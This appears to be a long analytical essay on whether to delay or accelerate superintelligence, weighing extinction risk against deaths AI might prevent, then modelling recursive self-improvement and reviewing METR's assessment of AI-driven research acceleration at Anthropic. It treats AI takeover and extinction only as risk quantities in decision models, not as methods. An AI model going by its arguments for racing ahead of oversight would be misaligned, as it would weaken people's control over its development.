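The most forceful reply came from a reader called Denkenberger, who argued that a future run by AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly as much as one run by people, and that over billions of years even a small difference would dwarf eight billion lives. Barnett responded that preventing an AI takeover now would probably not keep humans in charge forever. If people will lose control eventually, prevention only delays the loss by a very short time on astronomical scales. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but said that Barnett's argument requires this to be certain. If an AI-run universe were worth nothing, and preventing a takeover gave humanity one chance in a billion of keeping its 10²³ future lives, the expected gain would be 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times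 the number of people now alive.

That arithmetic is correct, but many people, including Barnett, distrust any argument in which a one-in-a-billion chance outweighs everyone alive. A more modest reply is that some long-run effects are easier to foresee than others. Charlie Guthmann imagines going back five million years and being told that humans would evolve. He could not have predicted the details, but he could reasonably have guessed that humans would become dominant and chimpanzees would decline. He also complains that Barnett claims ignorance of AI's long-run harms while treating its medical benefits as almost guaranteed.

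Concern for future people can also be a reason to favour speed. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it can make technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to spend much on protecting itself. Faster growth would shorten this period, which could improve the long-run odds of survival even if it raised the risk for a while.

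### How much safety must a delay buy?

Suppose that Barnett is right and only people now alive count. A delay is then worth it, measured in expected deaths, if

risk reduction × population > years of delay × deaths per year × share of those deaths that earlier AI would have prevented

Barnett puts the world population at eight billion, and Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year. Barnett would clearly accept, for example, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one.

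| | Expected lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost if AI would have prevented every death | Lives lost if AI would have prevented a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's delay, 10 points less risk | 800 million | 62 million | 6 million |
| Ten years' delay, 1 point less risk | 80 million | 620 million | 62 million |

The one-year delay is worthwhile by a wide margin, however many deaths AI would have prevented. The ten-year delay is worthwhile only if AI would have prevented less than about 13% of deaths. To reject the ten-year delay, Barnett therefore has to believe that AI would prevent a larger share than that, which is a medical claim rather than an ethical one.

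Barnett also says that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. That figure is too high, because at the current rate about 620 million people die in ten years, even counting accidents and murders. The correction doesn't change his verdict as long as AI would have prevented most of those deaths.

If AI would prevent every death, each year of delay has to cut the risk of extinction by almost 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a cut of about 0.08 points is enough.

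This limits how long anyone should be willing to wait. If the total risk is 1%, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would remove only one percentage point, which would justify waiting at most 16 months if AI would otherwise prevent every death. Vasco Grilo, a reader who broadly agrees with Barnett, puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. At that level the expected toll is 800 deaths, and on the same assumption, removing the whole risk would justify a delay of about seven minutes. Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is nearly certain, could use the same formula to justify waiting for generations. Barnett's case for speed depends mostly on his beliefs that the risk is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it.

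Slow drug approval matters less to this calculation than one might expect. Guthmann points out that even a drug AI invented instantly would take at least seven years or so to get approved. But if cures always arrive seven years after the AI does, delaying the AI by a decade still delays the cures by a decade. The share falls if ordinary medicine would have found the same cures anyway, or if people die of things no drug can fix.

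The formula also counts all deaths equally. This is reasonable if AI stops ageing, because an 85-year-old who dies just before the cure loses as much future as a child would. But if AI cures a few diseases and leaves ageing alone, many of the people who die because of a delay would have had only a few years left, while in an extinction everyone would lose about 40 years on average. In that case, the argument for waiting is stronger than the table suggests.

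### How much risk is wealth worth?

Accelerationists also promise prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for it. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He says the risk figure is made up and uses it only to see how the trade-off works.

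In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Average consumption (spending on goods and services) is about $40,000 per person a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Another year of AI is worth it as long as the growth rate divided by the extinction risk is more than six. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio is 10, so people should start using AI. As they get richer, though, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

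How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money adds less to people's well-being, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. They should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer while running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and they should never start.

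Jones also considers a single decision about whether to use AI, where all the risk comes at once. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in this version. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
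| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds little when γ is 2 or more because well-being has a ceiling. If being dead is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, then with γ at 2 no amount of money can raise well-being above 7. Ordinary growth would also take people part of the way to that ceiling without risking extinction. Longer life has no such ceiling because it adds years of life, which are also what extinction would take away.

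If Jones is right, accelerationists should base their case on medicine rather than wealth. I find this convincing for rich countries, where many people already have most of what money can buy. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption and so have reason to accept larger risks.

One of Jones's results favours speed for the sake of future generations, but it assumes that the choice is now or never. If he gives the distant future much more weight and AI halves the death rate, even a 90% risk of extinction is worth taking, because every later generation would live longer too. But if people could build a safer AI fifty years later, almost all of those generations would still get their extra years. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait if the risk can be lowered. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to cover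 pauses. Houlden later found an error in his code, and his corrected results include cases in which pausing is the best choice.

### When should people launch superintelligence?

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 with a paper that surprised many readers who knew him for his warnings about extinction. In reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, only more slowly. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than Russian roulette.

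He adopts the person-affecting view throughout and starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase the average person's expected remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

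The 97% cutoff depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 33%. The cutoff also falls if people care less about distant years. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3% a year, and putting this into his formula lowers the cutoff from 97% to about 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the cutoff would rise to about 72%. Even 33% is far more risk than most people would call safe. However, these figures apply only if there is no chance to launch later.

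Most of the paper is about waiting. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If r is the rate at which the risk declines, m₀ the yearly death rate now and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, his formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

For example, suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months, when the risk is still 19%. If safety work halves the risk each year, the best time is after about two and a half years, when the risk is 3%. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting barely lowers the risk. Long waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves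 at a moderate pace.

Bostrom's formula probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. He assumes that the death rate is constant, so an average of 40 years left to live means that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day adds up to less than 0.8% of the world's eight billion people a year, because the real death rate is low for the young and climbs steeply with age. With 0.8% in place of 2.5%, the best time to launch in the first example is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes about 11 years, rather than 19%, which takes eight months. The best time is somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

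Bostrom then allows the pace of safety work to vary. He expects especially fast progress just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can study that system and use it in their work. After a year or so, the easy improvements would run out. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to build the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists can welcome the advice to build quickly, but the pause would come when competition may be fiercest.

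An earlier timing paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Binder worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Sharing safety techniques could therefore sometimes increase the danger by making reckless people more willing to go ahead.

### Consent and irreversibility

The surgery comparison leaves out the fact that patients choose their own operations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, which is a plausible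 guess.

Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while healthy young people are more likely to survive a delay. Barnett adds that governments usually have to coerce people to slow a technology down. A majority vote would settle who decides, but if the majority chose to wait, some people who would have taken the risk would still die during the delay.

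Besides long and good lives for themselves, many existing people want their children to have children and humanity to continue. Critics made this point in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong. Bostrom replied there that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, and that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that its implications are worth working out. That is a fair defence of the research, but a paper that doesn't claim its premise is correct is a weak basis for policy. Another critic said that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including them would lower the risk worth taking.

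Extinction is also irreversible in a way that delay is not. In Jones's calculations, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones notes that many people feel the first is worse. One reason to agree is that survivors of the second could learn from their mistakes and rebuild. But the people who die during a delay can't be brought back either, and Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

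The two kinds of irreversible loss are easier to balance if people don't have to fix a launch date in advance. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and the best policy is to launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This policy does better than waiting for a fixed time, even though the tests he imagines can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The benefit depends on the people in charge being willing to wait when the results are bad.

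## What would make AI progress sustain itself?

Bostrom's timing models assume that people decide when superintelligence arrives. Controlling the timing would be harder if AI systems did most of the research behind their successors, and did it so well that progress no longer depended on hiring people or buying chips. Economists have an equation that shows under what conditions this could happen.

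### The growth equation

Software efficiency, A, is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. If a lab reaches the same standard with half the computing power, A doubles. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

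Let S be research input, the amount of research work under way at any moment. In 1995 Charles Jones, the economist who later wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, published an equation for the growth of technology, and several recent models of AI self-improvement start from it:

growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant that depends on the units. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. At 0.7, doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same team makes percentage gains half as fast each time A doubles.

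While people do the research, steady progress takes more and more of them. If S stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. If S keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at a fixed multiple of it:

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S = λ/β

This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 0.5, research input has to quadruple for efficiency to double. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort.

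Now suppose that AI systems can do all the research as well as people can, and that the lab's stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. (This assumes that a gain in training efficiency makes AI cheaper to run by the same factor.) S then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

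Better software makes growth faster if λ is larger than β, but growth slows down if λ is smaller, so the threshold is r = 1. Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions uses r for 1 + λ − β instead, but the two quantities are above 1 in exactly the same cases.

### Two worked cases

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes a little over ten months and the third about nine. The total time is 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …, or about 7.7 years. According to the equation, A has doubled infinitely many times by then, at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

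With λ = 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Efficiency never stops rising, but the eleventh doubling takes eight years.

The table compares the two cases with the borderline case, where λ is 1. Times are in years, and the first doubling takes one year in every case.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
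| Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient | 5.8 | 10 | 30 |
| Time until it is about a million times as efficient | 7.2 | 20 | 273 |
| Time until efficiency is infinite | 7.7 | never | never |

The cases look similar early on. The first three doublings take 2.6 years when r is 1.2 and 3.7 years when r is 0.7, a gap that would be easy to miss in noisy data.

A λ of 1.2 is also generous, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Forethought follows Jones in assuming λ is at most 1. An r of 1.2 could instead come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the singularity would come after 15 years. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply.

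On the other hand, the equation only covers AI researchers becoming cheaper. Forethought says it really describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence.

### Why no real system reaches infinity

Forethought doubts that anyone in the field expects the first case to continue to infinity. Progress would eventually reach a limit, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or the skills that the available training data can teach. The equation could still be accurate for a long time before that. If the limit is a million times today's level, the equation might describe most of the climb.

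A less familiar limit is the time each cycle of the loop takes, which Forethought calls the generation time. A lab has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research, but the equation treats growth as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped with the next. If a cycle always takes at least three months, at most 40 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that time, however large the gains are.

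Forethought proves that a stepwise process reaches a singularity only if its cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time, and its gains add up to infinity. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster computers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months, and so on. All the doublings would be complete after four years. If the cycles instead took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length would be infinite and there would be no singularity, even if each gain were vastly larger than the one before.

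In practice, some cycles of improvement are slow. Forethought estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and months to design better pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and helps it act, can take seconds. But a model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements unless the model itself got better.

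A minimum cycle time would still allow very fast progress. In the case where r is 1.2, suppose each cycle doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. Cycles would reach that minimum after nearly six years, and efficiency would then grow sixteenfold each year until something else slowed it. Forethought considers a similar sequence plausible, in which growth speeds up as machines take over from people, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then levels off.

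Rising growth rates therefore don't prove that a singularity is coming. Forethought gives the example of a capability measure that grows 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would still be finite on every date.

Whether progress appears to sustain itself also depends on the measure. METR's time horizon could become infinite if a model never failed at the kind of task METR tests. That would be impressive, but the model might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and training its successor could take as long as ever.

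### Faster, self-sustaining or accelerating

The claim that AI progress is nearing escape velocity could mean that AI speeds up AI research, that this feedback loop can sustain itself without growth in other inputs, or that the loop keeps getting faster.

AI can speed up research even if r is far below 1. Suppose a new AI tool triples every researcher's output and then never improves. Progress speeds up for a while, but ideas get harder to find, and growth eventually returns to the rate that growth in staff and chips can support. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. By itself, this is evidence only of a speed-up. A speed-up can still be drastic. If AI made all AI research ten times faster, the world would get a decade's progress every year without any change in the shape of the curve.

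A stronger claim is that the loop sustains itself, meaning that the growth rate would hold up even if the lab stopped adding chips and people. This requires r to be at least 1. "Escape velocity" fits this claim best, although a real rocket keeps slowing down after reaching escape velocity, which is closer to the case where r is 0.7.

The loop keeps getting faster only if r stays above 1. In the simple equation, this is almost the same as the condition for sustaining itself, since growth holds steady only if r is exactly 1. In practice, r can change. AI might push r above 1 at a lab for a year, until the easy improvements run out and r falls back below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a "growth spurt". A growth spurt can meet the paper's definition of self-sustaining acceleration, because the condition has to hold only at a given moment.

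*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. Each system has to help build a successor that is better at making improvements, either by needing less effort for a similar gain or by achieving more with the same resources, and that successor has to do the same. Shorter gaps between model releases aren't enough, because progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last, if more researchers work in parallel and share what they find.

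### Experiments need chips

The simple equation leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips. Epoch AI has estimated that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experimental training that didn't directly feed into a released model, and the rest went on final training runs. If a lab's hardware is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the number of experiments they can run.

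How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thinking and experiments count equally, and thinking rises a hundredfold while the number of chips for experiments stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. If it is 1, output rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and no amount of extra thinking could do more than double it.

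An elasticity below 1 would therefore stop the loop eventually, even if λ were larger than β. An elasticity of exactly 1 would only weaken it. In this example, r would have to be above 2 instead of 1 for the loop to sustain itself, because only half of the research effort grows with A.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models to the data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with seven other economists, describes the findings as inconclusive.

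Nobody knows how large experiments have to be. If small tests reliably show which ideas will work in large models, better software eases the bottleneck by letting a lab run more tests on the same chips. If some ideas can only be tested at the size of the latest models, better software doesn't ease it in this way. The economists suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power to see which shortage slows them more. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

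Progress in algorithms may also depend on having more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, new algorithms would be useless until a lab had more computing power, so a lab with fixed hardware would stop improving.

Another possible explanation is that labs found algorithms that suit large models because they were building larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. It is hard to tell from the record whether this is right, because the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

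### Tasks that people still have to do

The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Suppose a project consists of ten equally long tasks, done one after another. If AI does nine of them instantly and a person does the tenth at the usual speed, the project takes a tenth of the time. Making the AI better at those nine tasks then saves no more time. Research input stops rising with A, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. For the loop to continue, AI has to take over more of the remaining work. Automating the last few tasks can therefore help a lot. Going from 90% to 95% of the work would double the speed-up, from ten times to twenty.

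AI may help with some parts of a training process much more than others. Suppose a process uses 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two steps. If AI cuts the computing power needed for the first step by a factor of a thousand, the total is still just over 50, so efficiency has only about doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives kernels as an example of software with limited room for improvement. Kernels are the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, and one that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

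*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but a large early harvest doesn't show that it can reach the top of the tree. This is a fair warning about extrapolating from early successes, but it is weaker as a long-term forecast because later models may be able to solve harder problems.

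The easiest gains are likely to come on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. It is harder to check whether someone has chosen a good research direction, a skill researchers often call "taste". Software efficiency could therefore accelerate while broader abilities lag behind. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores could discover much better methods of learning, which would help with everything else.

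Training data could also be a bottleneck. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the text that models learn from more carefully seems to give a one-time gain. But AI systems may be able to keep producing new practice problems, so it isn't clear that a shortage of data would stop the loop.

Even if AI did all the work, large numbers of AI researchers might get in each other's way. With λ at 0.7, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 25 times as fast. Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that methods of organising parallel work have usually improved quickly enough to keep up with the supply of researchers. These methods might not keep up if automation made that supply explode. Anthropic's "agent teams",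 which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an attempt to solve this problem.

### When AI pays for its own chips

The analysis so far has held hardware fixed, which isolates the effect of software but is unrealistic. Better models earn more money, and companies spend it on more chips and data, which lead to better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore adds the strength of the software loop to the strengths of the loops that run through money. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the others a combined 0.5, neither would reach the threshold alone, but their total of 1.1 would exceed it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, derives the general condition for explosive growth in a network of industries where research in one makes research in the others more productive.

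An accelerationist can fairly count these loops toward escape velocity, since the extra chips come from AI's own success. But the loops are likely to be slower than the software loop. They also depend on investors, because AI labs currently fund much of their spending with money raised on expectations of future revenue. If investors lost confidence, these loops would weaken even if the software kept improving.

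### What the estimates show

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines experiments, human labour and AI labour into one measure of research effort. Leaving out the loops that run through money, progress sustains itself if

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In the simple equation, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to the familiar one that r must be above 1.

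The economists put r at about 1, because software efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the last term from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which implies that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The middle term is almost unknown, so they calculate the value needed for progress to sustain itself, which is about 15% more research effort for each extra ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

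The economists then make a rough guess at the real figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

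But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%, enough to pass the threshold. The economists think the effect is probably growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold also depends on how fast software is improving, and the paper lists widely differing estimates of that rate. The table shows what each estimate implies if research effort triples each year.

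| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The first two rows are for pretraining, and the others cover the whole process of making a model. If the tenfold estimate is right, even the rough figure of 9% is enough for the loop to sustain itself. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software efficiency isn't, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

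Two of the paper's nine economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That level of confidence seems right. Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) are also sceptical. They accept that AI progress has accelerated but point out that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They conclude from their model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

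That conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but the loop can still sustain itself if λ is at least as large as β. For example, if β is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, r is 1.4. Rising costs are also an imperfect guide to r, because higher pay for researchers can increase spending without producing more research.

Direct estimates of r often favour an explosion but rest on poor data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill note that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models gave a substantial probability that r is above 1. They consider the data weak and the underlying models misspecified, and they recommend experiments to measure the returns directly.

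Even a good measurement of r would describe only the present. Forethought points out that whether growth explodes depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, so a value above 1 today is evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. It would help to know how r has been changing and how far labs can shorten a generation. Forethought suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

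## Is AI progress close to sustaining itself?

Until late 2026, almost everything the public knew about how much AI speeds up AI research came from the companies doing that research. Then Anthropic let METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, study its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI.

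The study is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one leading laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that progress is about to sustain itself, because a feedback loop far too weak to sustain progress could also produce a doubling.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff did the work between August 12 and October 29, with unusually wide access. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training algorithms over time, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR is funded by donations and takes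 no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

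METR's staff also saw evidence they couldn't publish, and they disagreed about how to read it. Most settled on a doubling compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but said a true factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. The claim covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can grade.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, Infobae reports, though this figure is a guess. If the pace of progress has doubled, by that estimate it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

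Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

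METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it says it isn't confident.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, and McCandlish called the removals the right trade-off while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to care how the results looked.

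An earlier episode shows how much the public can miss. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and the company conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

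Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

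### What a doubled rate implies

To double the overall pace of progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra points out that capabilities improve through both computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to account for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace. Algorithms then have to improve three times as fast to double the total. But finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times as much thinking.

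Cotra's own range is four to nine. She raises this to allow for ideas getting harder to find, and reaches a gain in research labour of about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. She compares this to a bubble where every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar number in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with a previous model a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Cotra's figure of ten also depends on several rough assumptions, so the two numbers may agree partly by luck.

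Even a tenfold gain for researchers doesn't mean that progress can sustain itself. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would by itself give ten units of progress a year, and that each unit improves research enough to yield another half unit. Those five extra units yield two and a half more, and so on:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

Suppose people and chips contribute ten units of progress, and each unit of progress leads AI to add another half unit. The total approaches twenty units, so AI doubles the pace of progress with a feedback loop of strength 0.5, but all the later units depend on the first ten. In general, a loop of strength L, where L is below 1, multiplies the steady pace by 1 ÷ (1 − L). A 1.9-fold speed-up therefore implies a strength of 0.47, if all of it came from feedback that has reached a steady level. On the same assumption, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies 0.23, and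 its high figure of 3 implies 0.67. Progress can sustain itself only if the strength is at least 1, in which case the total has no limit.

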